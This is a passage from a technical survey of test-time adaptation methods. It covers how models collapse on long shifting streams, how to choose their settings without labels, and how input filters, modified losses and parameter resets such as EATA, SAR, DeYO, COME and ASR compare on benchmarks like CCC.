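ETA, SAR and CoTTA gained accuracy over the 20 visits to the corruptions and lost accuracy over the 20 visits to the styles. After four visits to the styles, SAR, RoTTA and CoTTA were still more accurate than when they had started. The table lists SAR as a success, but by the twentieth visit it was only 0.6 points above the frozen model and losing about half a point per visit, so it would probably have fallen below the frozen model within two more visits.

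Both tests changed conditions on a fixed schedule, as CCC does. The researchers made a version of CCC in which each condition lasts for a random time, and tested one ordering of it. Random timing made little difference on the easy level. On the hard level, ROID rose from 9.6% to 16.5%, and resetting it at fixed intervals, which had helped on the regular stream, now made it slightly worse. A test with a fixed schedule can therefore make a method look better than it is if the method's timing happens to match that schedule.

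### Driving, medicine and text

No published test on real driving or medical images seems to come close to the length of CCC. The ten-round driving test in the first section contained 16,000 images, which a camera recording ten frames per second would capture in 27 minutes. The test on heart scans had 230 cases and restored the original model before each one. Press and colleagues noted that the existing datasets of changing real scenes consisted of clips lasting 10 to 20 seconds. For driving and medical imaging, the evidence on slow failure therefore comes from artificially corrupted photographs.

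Adaptation has been tested somewhat better on text. *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gave question-answering models a stream of 11 tasks, including questions with typing errors, questions in Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, and trivia. Scores were the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. The frozen model scored 55.9% regardless of task order, while Tent scored 36.0%, 19.7% and 8.3% in three different orders. On a second model, which had extra robustness training, Tent did best in the order that had been its worst on the first model. It scored 55.9% in that order, still below the frozen version's 59.9%. The worst order for one model is therefore not necessarily the worst for another.

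Only the researchers' own method beat the frozen model on these long streams, by about one to two points. They also designed the benchmark, so the method needs an independent test.

### Choosing settings without labels

Every learning rule has settings, such as the learning rate, that the operator must fix in advance. Engineers normally try several values and keep the ones that do best on labelled validation data. In *On Pitfalls of Test-time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that settings for adaptation are very hard to choose this way, because the result on each batch depends on the updates from all earlier batches. Even when they tuned the settings with the test labels, no method worked on every common type of shift.

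Tuning a method's settings on the test labels can inflate its score, because it won't have those labels in deployment. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured this effect by choosing the settings in several other ways. These are some of their results on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model scored 18.0%.

| Settings chosen for | Tent (%) | EATA (%) |
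|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Most consistent answers on altered copies | 29.8 | 23.4 |
| Best accuracy on source data afterwards | 28.0 | 28.9 |
| Best accuracy on another dataset | 31.1 | 14.6 |
| Best accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3 | 32.3 |
| Best accuracy on all the test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 |

Choosing settings by lowest entropy selects collapsed models, because they have the lowest entropy. Rusak and colleagues had recommended tuning on held-out ImageNet-C corruptions and keeping those settings for other datasets. In this comparison, using settings from another dataset worked for Tent but left EATA worse than the frozen model. Settings chosen with a hundred labels usually came within a point of the best choice, though not for EATA here.

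Settings are harder to choose for longer streams. On a single pass through CIFAR-100-C, Tent reached 59.6% accuracy with settings borrowed from another dataset. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the data ten times, choosing settings the same way gave 28.7%, far below the frozen model's 53.6%, although the best settings still reached 60.4%. Press and colleagues had a similar problem with EATA. They tuned it on a few held-out corruptions and got a weak penalty, which raised accuracy on concatenated ImageNet-C from 41.8% to 46.7% but cut it on the hard level of CCC from 8.7% to 3.8%. They went back to the stronger penalty because it did better on CCC, so they chose it using test results.

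The problem is no easier in medicine. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports that in medical image segmentation, entropy and consistency fluctuate under shift and give unstable results across centres. A hospital would do better to label a small sample of its own scans than to rely on either signal.

### Counting the time an update takes

In most tests, the next batch arrives only after the model has finished updating. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* describes a stricter test, in which inputs arrive at a constant speed and slow methods fall behind. In that test, SHOT (2020) did better than SAR (2023).

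The delays can be large. In the text experiments by Liu and colleagues, the frozen model took 0.032 seconds per question, their method took 0.043 and CoTTA took 0.196. If ten questions arrived every second, CoTTA could process only about half of them on that hardware.

### A test protocol

The following protocol is meant for a labelled recording of the intended conditions, or for CCC if none exists. The numbers are starting points that an assessor can tighten.

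1. **Settings.** Write down the method, its settings and how the engineers chose them. Any labelled data they used for tuning must be separate from the test, and the tuning streams should be as long as the test streams.
2. **Length.** Run the model for at least as many inputs as it will process in service before someone restores its source parameters. A ten-frame camera produces 864,000 images a day, so a model that returns to its source parameters every night needs runs of that length. If nobody plans to restore the parameters, no finite test is long enough, and the operator should set a limit.
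3. **Seeds.** Vary the order and speed of the changes, include random durations and returning conditions, and report every run. Nine independent runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 28%. Bringing that down to 5% takes 59 runs.
4. **Baselines.** Give the frozen model exactly the same inputs. If the network has batch normalisation, also test recomputed statistics.
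5. **Speed.** Use the hardware that will be in service, supply inputs at their real rate, and count late answers as errors.
6. **Worst window.** Divide each run into windows of 10,000 inputs, and report the lowest accuracy in any window and the largest shortfall against the frozen model. A model that is 10 points better than frozen for nine-tenths of a run and 40 points worse for the rest still looks 5 points better on average. With 750 windows, chance alone can push the lowest accuracy down by about 1.5 points. If labelling everything costs too much, 1,000 random labels per window give a standard error of at most 1.6 points.
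7. **Stopping rule.** Before the run, set a minimum acceptable accuracy and a permitted shortfall against the frozen model. Stop and record a failure if any window falls below the minimum, or if two in a row exceed the shortfall. Never stop early because the results look good. If accuracy is still falling at the planned end, keep going until it levels off or the model fails.

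## Filtering inputs and changing the loss to prevent collapse

Collapse is easier to prevent than to reverse, so many methods intervene before or during each update. Some skip inputs that look unreliable, and others minimise a loss other than plain entropy. Both kinds have done well in short tests, but several methods have failed in long ones.

### How EATA chooses its inputs

ETA and EATA use the same filter, which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. For each input, the program computes the entropy H of the predicted probabilities p, and the cosine similarity between p and a running average m of earlier predictions. The similarity is 1 when p and m have the same proportions and near 0 when they have little in common. The input's weight in the loss is

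S = e^(H₀ − H) if H < H₀ and cos(p, m) < ε, and otherwise 0

The model still makes a prediction for an input with zero weight but does not learn from it. For ImageNet, ε is 0.05 and H₀ is 0.4 ln 1000, or about 2.76. After each batch, m becomes 90% of its old value plus 10% of the batch's average prediction.

Suppose that m gives 5% to "geyser" and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999 classes. Here are three predictions that also spread their remaining probability evenly:

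| Prediction | Entropy | Similarity to m | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry, 90% | 1.02 | 0.02 | 5.7 |
| Lorry, 50% | 4.15 | 0.03 | 0 (too uncertain) |
| Geyser, 90% | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0 (too similar) |

The model learns only from the first image, whether or not it shows a lorry. The weight rises to about 16 for a completely certain prediction, so a confident error gets a larger weight than a hesitant one. However, the entropy gradient shrinks as a prediction approaches certainty.

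Even a prediction split evenly between 15 classes passes the entropy limit, with an entropy of 2.71, but the similarity test would usually reject it. If m were even across all 1,000 classes, a prediction would need a top probability of roughly 63% to pass the similarity test. This test also gives some protection against a dominant class. As geyser predictions multiply, m shifts towards "geyser", and the program skips more of them.

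On ImageNet-C images with severe Gaussian noise, the entropy threshold and weighting cut the error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and adding the similarity test cut it to 65.0%. These steps reduced the number of images used for updates from 50,000 to 26,694 and then to 19,121. On a stream that mixed all 15 corruptions at top severity, EATA reached 26.6% accuracy, while the frozen model reached 18.0% and Tent 2.3%. But the filter alone did not protect ETA on the hard level of CCC, where its accuracy was 0.3%.

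### SAR and the dispute over large gradients

SAR came from the observation that gradients surge as a model collapses. Niu and colleagues wanted to skip inputs with large gradients, but typical gradient sizes differ between models and between shifts, which makes a threshold hard to set. They filtered by entropy instead, since its range depends only on the number of classes. Some inputs with low entropy still have large gradients, so SAR also changes the update:

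1. It computes the gradient g of the entropy at the current parameters θ.
2. It moves temporarily to θ + ρg/‖g‖, which is approximately the point within distance ρ where entropy is highest.
3. It computes the gradient there.
4. It returns to θ and takes a step using that second gradient.

This favours flat regions, where small parameter changes have little effect on the entropy, so a bad update should do less harm. The second gradient requires another forward and backward pass.

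*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) compared several methods on ImageNet-C images sorted by class. On a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, SAR averaged 36.3% accuracy, the frozen model 30.6% and Tent 24.7%. SAR still failed on some corruptions, such as elastic distortion, where its accuracy was 6.6%, against 18.7% for the frozen model.

Nielen and colleagues dispute that large gradients cause collapse. They ranked images by the size of their gradients before adaptation, then adapted the model separately on images from different parts of the ranking. The results were nearly the same for each part, and leaving out the images with the largest gradients did not prevent collapse. They conclude that large gradients are a symptom of collapse. Because they measured gradients only at the start, their test does not rule out harm from images whose gradients grow later. It still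 weakens the original case for SAR.

They offer another reason why entropy filters can help. When a shift pushes part of one class across the boundary into another, many of the misclassified images lie near that boundary, where entropy is high, so skipping uncertain images removes many of the errors. If this is right, the filter should fail when the errors lie far from the boundary.

### Confident errors pass a confidence filter

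The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographed land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so a model can learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. *Entropy is not Enough* divided the images into four groups by bird and background. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy, which a confidence filter would select for learning, had the most errors.

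The paper's method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), adds a second test. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

PLPD = p(ŷ | original) − p(ŷ | shuffled)

Here ŷ is the class the model predicts for the original image. Suppose a model is 95% confident that a water bird on a woodland background is a land bird. If it relied on the trees, shuffling might lower its confidence only to 93%, a difference of 0.02, but the drop would probably be much larger if it relied on the bird's shape. DeYO learns only from images with low entropy and a large enough difference. Computing the difference takes one extra forward pass per image.

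The paper also used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours are misleading clues to the label.

| Method | Waterbirds, average (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | ColoredMNIST, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 83.2 | 64.9 | 20.1 |
| Tent | 83.0 | 54.1 | 9.8 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 52.4 | 18.0 |
| SAR | 82.6 | 53.4 | 12.4 |
| DeYO | 87.4 | 73.9 | 67.4 |

On Waterbirds, EATA and SAR lost more than 11 points of accuracy in the worst group, while their average accuracy fell by less than one point. Someone who checked only the average would miss most of the harm. Neither method did better than Tent, which has no filter.

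DeYO fixes this problem by assuming that shape is a reliable clue. That assumption may not suit tissue images, where texture also matters. On tissue from four kinds of cancer, Nielen and colleagues found that DeYO lowered a ResNet's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) from 86.6% to 76.1%, though it slightly improved a vision transformer. DeYO can also be unstable. With foggy images in class order, its accuracy on the ResNet-50 with group normalisation averaged 39.7%, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points between runs.

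A stricter entropy threshold does not solve the problem either. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on snowy images and let it learn only from those it classified most confidently. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell, as it had without the filter.

### COME: allowing the model to remain uncertain

COME changes the loss so that a model can reduce entropy without choosing a class. For K classes with logits z_k, let T = Σ e^(z_k). The method divides a total of 1 between a belief b_k in each class and an uncertainty u:

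b_k = (e^(z_k) − 1)/T

u = K/T

It then minimises the entropy of the beliefs and u together. For the pixel with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for road, pavement and car, the beliefs are 0.575, 0.155 and 0, and u is 0.270. With logits of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the beliefs are 0.132, 0.060 and 0, and u is 0.808. Minimising entropy increases the largest of these values, which is the belief in "road" in the first case and the uncertainty, u, in the second.

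Trained models tend to be overconfident, so u is often too small for this to help. COME therefore also treats the length of the logit vector as a constant when it computes the gradient. This prevents an update from reducing entropy just by making the logits larger. One class can still dominate the predictions, because logit vectors of any length can favour the same class. The length can also drift over a long run, because it is held constant only within each update.

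Zhang and colleagues reported that COME improved accuracy by up to 34.5%, and it kept both Tent and SAR stable in their test on snow. However, in the long runs by Lim and colleagues, adding COME lowered ETA's average accuracy across the three levels of CCC from 20.86% to 2.35%, far below the frozen model's 17.3%. EATA fell only from 29.84% to 28.03% with COME, probably because its weight penalty limited the drift. In the test of recurring picture styles, COME raised EATA's average from 41.6% to 45.1%. COME may therefore be a useful addition to a method that is already stable, but it should not be the only protection against collapse.

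### Ranked entropy minimisation: learning from hidden parts

In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Han, Na and Hwang (2025) try to make entropy fall more gradually. Their method, REM, uses a vision transformer's attention scores to find the parts of an image most likely to contain the object. It then makes a series of copies with more and more of those parts hidden. Hiding more normally makes predictions less accurate and less certain, and the method uses this order in two losses:

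- A consistency loss trains the prediction for each copy to match the predictions for copies with less hidden. The program treats the less hidden prediction as a fixed target.
- A ranking loss, max(0, H_less − H_more + margin), applies when the less hidden copy does not have lower entropy by at least the margin.

If the model's prediction has an entropy of 0.9 on the whole image and 0.7 on a partly hidden copy, the ranking loss is 0.2 plus the margin, and the update lowers the entropy on the whole image.

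On the short ImageNet-C stream used to test CoTTA, REM had an error of 39.2%, compared with 55.8% for the frozen model, 51.0% for Tent and 35.7% for a model that adapted with true labels. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the error from 28.2% to 9.4%.

These losses slow the fall in entropy but do not rule out a model that predicts the same class for every image. If the model gives one class a probability of 1 for every copy of every image, the consistency loss is zero. The ranking loss equals the margin but has no gradient, so it can't move the model away from that prediction. In long tests by Lim and colleagues, REM fell below the frozen model in eight of its nine runs on the hard level of CCC.

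### ZeroSiam and SAR²: opposing a dominant class

ZeroSiam adds a small linear layer, the predictor, between the network's features and its classifier. Each image then produces two sets of probabilities from one pass through the main network: p_r, which bypasses the predictor, and p_o, which goes through it. The loss is

L = H(p_o) + D(p_o, p_r)

where D measures the difference between the two and is zero when they match. The program treats p_r as fixed when it computes the gradient of D, which is the "stopped gradient" in descriptions of the method. The difference term can therefore pull p_o towards p_r but not p_r towards p_o.

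The predictor initially leaves the features unchanged, so the two outputs start out identical. Raising one class's score for every input is a simple change that a linear layer can learn quickly. When the predictor learns it, p_o moves away from p_r and the penalty grows. The model's answers come from p_r, so this change does not directly affect them.

Chen and colleagues tested ZeroSiam on snowy images with a ResNet-50. The logits grew slowly and then levelled off, the dominance of one class decreased, and accuracy stayed above Tent's. ZeroSiam thus countered both shortcuts they had identified. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that the entropy settles above a positive minimum. But the loss is still zero if p_o and p_r both assign all probability to the same class for every input. The protection therefore depends on how the model learns, and it would take a long test to see whether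 it lasts.

SAR², the 2025 extension of SAR, keeps a running average of the features for each class and adds two terms to the loss. One reduces the correlation between features across these averages. The other raises the entropy of the model's prediction for a central feature of all the classes, because a feature that represents every class equally should not favour any of them. On a ResNet-50 with changing corruptions and class frequencies, Niu and colleagues reported a 21.9% gain in accuracy over SAR. Without labels, the class averages depend on the model's predictions, so they become less useful as errors accumulate.

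### Balancing the classes, and when it does harm

Nielen and colleagues counter a dominant class by giving each input's entropy the weight

w = 1/(K · P(ŷ))

where K is the number of classes and P(ŷ) is a running estimate of how often the model predicts the class ŷ. In the earlier four-input example, the model puts three inputs in the positive class and one in the negative class, so their weights are 0.67 and 2. The first update then moves the shared bias by 0.042 instead of 0.121. The fourth input still crosses the boundary, but after eight updates instead of four. In that example, the loss only delays the failure.

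It did better on real images. Besides preventing the failures between hospitals described earlier, it raised balanced accuracy across four medical datasets by an average of 4.2 points for ResNets and 2.6 for vision transformers, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for Tent.

Some of this gain may be available without adaptation. On the hospital images, the frozen ResNet had a balanced accuracy of 87.4% but a ROC-AUC of 97.0%. ROC-AUC measures how well a model's scores rank tumours above normal tissue, regardless of the threshold between them. The frozen model already ranked the images well, so many of its errors probably came from a badly placed threshold. A hospital with a small labelled sample could try moving that threshold before adapting the model. Across the four datasets, no adaptation method improved average ROC-AUC by more than one point.

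Like SHOT's diversity term, this loss can do harm if the true classes are unbalanced. Suppose 95% of the objects in front of a camera are cars and 5% are pedestrians, and the model predicts them in those proportions. Each predicted pedestrian then has 19 times the weight of each predicted car. If the model mistakes a few shadows for pedestrians, those errors get the extra weight too.

Nielen and colleagues measured a temporary version of this problem by presenting ImageNet-C images in class order. They tried two settings for the running estimate, one averaging over roughly the last 10 batches and one over roughly the last 100.

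| Method | ResNet-50, shuffled (%) | ResNet-50, class order (%) | Transformer, shuffled (%) | Transformer, class order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 31.4 | 31.4 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Tent | 32.2 | 30.3 | 51.9 | 53.0 |
| Balanced, about 10 batches | 48.8 | 38.2 | 64.4 | 42.2 |
| Balanced, about 100 batches | 49.7 | 46.8 | 64.9 | 56.2 |

With the shorter average, the transformer lost 22 points when the images came in class order and ended up 11 points below Tent, though still above the frozen model. When one class really dominates the stream, the loss reduces the weight of correct predictions and increases the weight of stray errors. A longer average helps if other classes soon return, but not if they stay rare for months, as pedestrians might for a motorway camera.

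In a separate test with severe class imbalance, the loss raised the transformer's balanced accuracy by 14.2 points, to 54.0%, compared with 45.7% for Tent. But balanced accuracy counts a rare class as much as a common one, which favours a method that predicts rare classes more often. The motorway camera's operator would also need to know how many extra false pedestrian alarms the loss produces.

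## Restoring and resetting parameters

Filters and modified losses slow a model's drift but don't limit how far it can eventually go. Many methods therefore pull the parameters back towards their source values, either a little at every update or all at once. This requires a stored copy of those values, which can be small if the method adapts only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. In ResNet-50, these make up only about 53,000 of the 25.5 million parameters. For safety, the important difference between these methods is whether they limit how far the model can move from the version that was tested, how long an error can last, or neither.

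### Small corrections at every update

After every update, CoTTA's random restoration resets each of the student's weights to its source value with a small probability p. Wang, Fink and colleagues set p to 0.01, while Press and colleagues give 0.001 for their longer tests. Half the weights return to their source values at least once within 69 updates when p is 0.01, and within 693 when it is 0.001.

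Suppose that the loss pushes one weight by the same amount g at every update. Its average distance d from the source value settles where the pushes and the restorations balance:

d = (1 − p)(d + g), which gives d = g(1 − p)/p

The weight therefore ends up 99g away on average if p is 0.01, and 999g away if p is 0.001. This is not a fixed limit, because a stronger push moves the weight further. The network as a whole also never returns to its source state. Most of its weights hold adapted values at any moment, and these help determine the gradients that push a restored weight away again. That may be why CoTTA did worse than the frozen model on the easy and medium levels of CCC, the benchmark of slowly changing corruptions.

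ROID, which Marsden, Döbler and Yang introduced in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023), averages the current weights with the source weights. In its simplest form, such averaging moves every parameter a small fraction λ of the way back after each update:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ_source

If λ equals p, averaging and random restoration leave the parameters at the same average distance from their original values under the same constant update, but averaging avoids the random jumps. On ImageNet-C with the transformer ViT-B-16, ROID's error was 45.0%, compared with 60.2% for the frozen model, 49.8% for EATA and 77.0% for CoTTA. The paper's title indicates that ROID has other parts besides averaging, so averaging may not account for all of the improvement.

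Lim and colleagues explain that CMF extends ROID by also updating the source copy with the current model. This can help when conditions return. After 20 visits to the same four corruptions, CMF reached 39.4% accuracy and ROID 38.0%. But on the hard level of CCC, CMF's accuracy fell below the frozen model's, while ROID's stayed well above it. Updating the source copy can pass the current model's errors into it, though these tests do not show whether that caused CMF's lower accuracy.

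### Penalties for moving away

EATA adds a penalty to its filtered entropy loss:

L = S·H + β Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i,source)²

Here S is the weight from EATA's input filter, β sets the overall strength of the penalty, and ω_i measures the importance of parameter i. To calculate ω_i, the program runs the source model on 2,000 unlabelled images from ordinary conditions and treats its top predictions as labels. It then averages the squared gradient of the usual classification loss for each parameter:

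ω_i = average of (∂L_class/∂θ_i)²

The penalty uses an estimate of the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a parameter affects the model's predictions. The program computes this estimate once, before adaptation begins. Niu and colleagues found that about 300 images were enough for stable results, and that the penalty added only 9.8 MB of memory.

The penalty holds parameters with higher importance ω_i closer to their source values. If the entropy loss has gradient g for a parameter, the penalty's gradient cancels it when the parameter is g/(2βω_i) from its source value. With β at 2,000, the setting for ImageNet, and a gradient of 0.04, a parameter with an importance of 0.001 stops 0.01 from its source value, while one with an importance of 0.00001 can move 1.0.

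When Niu and colleagues ran Tent through the ImageNet-C corruptions without resetting it, its accuracy on clean images fell rapidly towards zero after the first three corruption types. EATA's penalty kept its clean accuracy close to the original level.

However, the program measures importance under the old conditions, and a parameter that hardly matters on a clear day may matter in fog. With a vision transformer on the medium level of CCC, EATA scored 38.5%, below the frozen model's 42.0%. Press and colleagues could not fix this by strengthening the penalty.

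PeTTA, from Hoang and colleagues, strengthens the penalty as the model moves away from its source. The pull back toward the source then grows faster than the distance, but this can also prevent useful learning. In the test with four recurring corruptions, PeTTA's accuracy was 11.9% on the first visit and 12.4% on the twentieth. ETA, which has no penalty, ended at 35.8%, so PeTTA was stable but missed most of the possible gain.

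### A full reset every 1,000 updates

RDumb is much simpler. It uses ETA's filtered loss and restores the source parameters every 1,000 updates, whatever state the model is in. In the original tests, its average accuracy was 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% on the easy, medium and hard levels of CCC. Without the resets, ETA did worse than the frozen model on the medium and hard levels.

Press and colleagues chose the interval using four corruption types that they kept out of the main test. They repeated these types until each run had 750,000 images. The table also shows how long each interval would last for a camera recording 30 frames a second, with images processed in batches of 64.

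| Updates between resets | Accuracy (%) | Images between resets | Time between resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 42.1 | 8,000 | 4 minutes |
| 250 | 44.4 | 16,000 | 9 minutes |
| 500 | 46.0 | 32,000 | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 46.7 | 64,000 | 36 minutes |
| 1,500 | 46.5 | 96,000 | 53 minutes |
| 2,000 | 46.4 | 128,000 | 71 minutes |

Frequent resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA learns quickly. On each of the four corruptions, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, then fell more slowly than it had risen. A model that resets every 125 updates never reaches that peak, while one that resets every 1,000 spends about four-fifths of its time past it. An operator could halve the interval from 1,000 updates to 500 and lose only 0.7 points of accuracy, which may be a good trade in a safety-critical system.

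The best reset interval depends on the method, so an engineer who wants to use RDumb's interval with another method needs to test it first. When Lim and colleagues put fixed resets into their own method, ASR, an interval of 20,000 updates worked best. At 1,000 updates, accuracy across the three levels of CCC averaged 7.7%, below the frozen model's 17.3%.

Resetting on a fixed schedule also discards useful adaptation. Lim and colleagues ran ETA with RDumb's resets and compared its accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 40% of resets made the model worse, by 11.6 points on average, and the rest improved it by 4.3 points. When accuracy dropped, it took an average of 214 batches to recover. By these figures, the average reset immediately lowered accuracy by about two points, yet the resets raised ETA's overall accuracy on the hard level from 0.3% to 9.8% because they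 prevented later damage.

### Why a reset limits the duration of harm but not its size

With regular full resets, no adapted parameter can carry an error for longer than one reset interval. RDumb resets every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. With a camera recording 30 frames a second, that takes about 36 minutes, in which a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 36 km. At ten frames a second, it takes 1 hour 47 minutes, so an operator should set the limit in hours or minutes as well as in updates.

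Periodic resets don't limit how wrong the model can become between them. Suppose the frozen model is right half the time, and the adapting model collapses midway between two resets. Over the 18 minutes until the next reset, the adapting model gives 32,000 almost useless answers and makes about 16,000 more errors than the frozen model would have. The reset ends the collapse, but the same conditions can cause another immediately. Resets therefore can't protect a system in which a single error, such as a missed pedestrian, is unacceptable.

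In some tests, resetting did not keep average accuracy above the frozen model's. Press and colleagues found that RDumb scored 8.0% with a Swin transformer on the hard level of CCC, while the frozen model scored 9.3%. Lim and colleagues ran ROID on the same level with ViT-Tiny, a very small transformer. It scored 0.1%, the level of random guessing, with no resets, with periodic resets and with ASR.

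Limiting how far parameters can move does not directly limit the harm either, because a small change can alter many answers if the inputs lie near a class boundary. A developer would have to test how accuracy changes within the distance limit before using it as evidence of safety.

### Resets that depend on the model's behaviour

SAR resets only when the model appears to have collapsed. It keeps a running average of the entropy of the model's predictions, weighting the old average at 90% and the latest value at 10%, and restores the adapted parameters when the average falls below 0.2. With 1,000 classes, an entropy of 0.2 roughly corresponds to giving one class a probability of 98%.

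Niu and colleagues tested this trigger on images in class order. It raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% on images with snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on images with frost. It did not help a ResNet-50 on images with elastic distortion, where accuracy stayed at about half the frozen model's. An adapted model can be much less accurate than the frozen one without its predictions becoming confident enough to set off this trigger.

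RDumb++ looks for sudden changes instead. For each new prediction, Mishra calculates the entropy H and compares it with the recent mean μ and standard deviation σ. The program resets the model if

|H − μ|/σ > k

Another version applies the same test to the difference between the current probabilities and a reference representing past predictions. On shortened runs of CCC's medium level, the two versions averaged 44.2% and 43.8% with full resets, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. The entropy version's advantage was 5.7 points when conditions changed fastest and 0.5 when they changed slowest. Partial resets, which moved the parameters halfway back to the source, gave almost no improvement over RDumb.

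These gains are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a new deployment, because Mishra chose k on the same benchmark. Changing k from 2.5 to 3.0 lowered the entropy version's accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half its average gain. The trigger also mostly detects changes in the weather, such as fog turning to snow. It may never fire if the model deteriorates slowly, because the recent mean moves with it.

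*Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization*, or ABR, watches for predictions that change from one version of the model to the next. Wang, Tong and colleagues run the current and previous versions on the same images and find the images whose predicted class has changed. They weight these "label flips" by the current confidence and by how much the confidence has risen, then smooth the total over time. If F is the current value and F_min the lowest so far, which occurred at time t_min, ABR acts when

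F − F_min > β√(t − t_min)

where β is a fixed threshold. It then mixes the source and current parameters:

θ ← λθ_source + (1 − λ)θ, with λ = F/(F + F_min)

If F is three times its minimum, λ is 0.75, so a quarter of the current deviation from the source remains. ABR averaged 51.4%, 43.7% and 12.7% on the three levels of CCC. The paper compares these scores with RDumb's, but ABR builds on EATA, so EATA with periodic resets is a fairer comparison. Lim and colleagues measured 50.0%, 39.9% and 11.1% for that combination, so ABR is ahead by 1.5, 3.8 and 1.6 points. However, ABR has to store and run the previous version of the model, and it is not guaranteed to ever return fully to the source.

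### ASR: choosing when and which layers to reset

Lim and colleagues designed ASR, short for Adaptive and Selective Reset, to act before collapse and keep some of what the model has learned. It averages the logits over each batch, applies the softmax function to get probabilities p̂, and computes the concentration

C = Σ p̂ log p̂

C is the negative of the entropy, so it rises as the batch's predictions favour fewer classes. If two images have logits (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), their average is (2, 2, 0) and C is −0.89. If both have logits (4, 0, 0), C rises to −0.18, although neither prediction is more confident than before.

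ASR resets the model when C exceeds its own running average. After each reset, the average starts again from a high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset. The share of layers to reset is

r = r₀ + λ_r(C − C̄), up to a maximum of 1

where C̄ is the running average. For ResNet-50, r₀ is 0.5 and λ_r is 20. If C exceeds the average by 0.01, the program restores the 70% of layers nearest the output, and if it exceeds the average by 0.025 or more, it restores them all. ASR starts from the output because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there.

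A penalty like EATA's then pulls the model towards a long-term average of its earlier adapted parameters, and pulls harder when the adapted and source models disagree on more inputs. The penalty helps recover useful learning but can also preserve damage. When the researchers slightly delayed the resets in the test of recurring corruptions, more damaged parameters entered the average, and ETA's accuracy with ASR fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, lower than with no safeguard.

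ROID with ASR averaged 22.21% on the hard level of CCC, compared with 15.41% for periodic resets. Lim and colleagues tested the parts of ASR on one run at each level, always starting from ROID, to find out which ones mattered.

| Safeguard added to ROID | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 40.2 | 11.8 |
| SAR's entropy trigger | 49.7 | 40.1 | 5.3 |
| Full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.6 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
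| DA-TTA, which resets after a large shift from the source data | 46.0 | 35.8 | 15.5 |
| ASR's reset rule alone | 50.7 | 41.7 | 19.4 |
| ASR with a fixed interval of 20,000 updates | 49.8 | 40.6 | 17.2 |
| ASR, resetting every layer | 49.8 | 40.4 | 16.0 |
| ASR without the penalty | 51.0 | 42.2 | 20.2 |
| Complete ASR | 51.2 | 42.4 | 21.4 |

Most of the gain on the hard level comes from the timing and the choice of layers. The penalty adds only about a point, so an operator worried that it might preserve old errors could leave it out.

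The researchers tuned ASR's settings using labels for 5% of one hard-level run, and the table above includes that run. This probably did not inflate the main result much, because the tuned run scored 21.4%, below the average of the nine runs, whose scores ranged from 20.4% to 24.3%. But a deployed system may have no comparable labelled data. The settings also differ between networks (λ_r is 20 for ResNet-50 and 0.1 for ViT-B-16), so a third network would need its own tuning.

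Small design changes can also stop the trigger from working. Averaging the probabilities instead of the logits gave an accuracy of 0.7% on the hard level, and using a different formula for the speed of the running average gave 0.3%.

A queue of cars can raise C, just as collapse does. Lim and colleagues argue that such false alarms do little harm, and when they grouped the images by class with δ at 0.1, ASR's accuracy fell only from 49.5% to 49.1%. But with 1,000 classes, two images from the same stretch have only about a 1% chance of sharing a class at that setting, so a motorway camera would be a much harder test.

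### Keeping several adapted models

ReservoirTTA (Vray and colleagues, 2025) keeps several adapted models, so that learning about one condition need not overwrite learning about another. In tests by Lim and colleagues, it raised ETA's accuracy on the medium level of CCC from 19.0% to 42.0%. On the hard level, ETA with ReservoirTTA still scored only 1.2%, slightly below the frozen model's 1.3%. ReservoirTTA also did not help ROID when conditions returned. ROID scored 37.1% with it on the twentieth visit to the four corruptions, slightly less than without it. Keeping several models does not in itself limit errors, and the method could reuse a damaged model when its condition returns.

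### Choosing a safeguard

Of these safeguards, only a full reset on a fixed schedule gives a limit that doesn't depend on the data. A sensible design would therefore combine scheduled resets with a soft pull towards the source between them, as ROID with periodic resets does. A trigger can help by bringing a reset forward, but it should not be able to postpone the scheduled one. The reset must also clear everything else the method has accumulated, including stored averages like ASR's, because old errors can return through anything left behind.

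| Safeguard | What it limits | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Random restoration (CoTTA) | Average distance, but only if updates stay small | When all the weights adapt; add a scheduled full reset |
| Fisher penalty (EATA) | Distance of important parameters, without a fixed maximum | When accuracy in the original conditions must survive and a sample of them is available |
| Averaging with the source (ROID) | Average distance, but only if updates stay small | As the default between scheduled resets |
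| Averaging with a moving reference (CMF) | Neither distance from the source nor time | When conditions recur and are mild; avoid it under severe shift |
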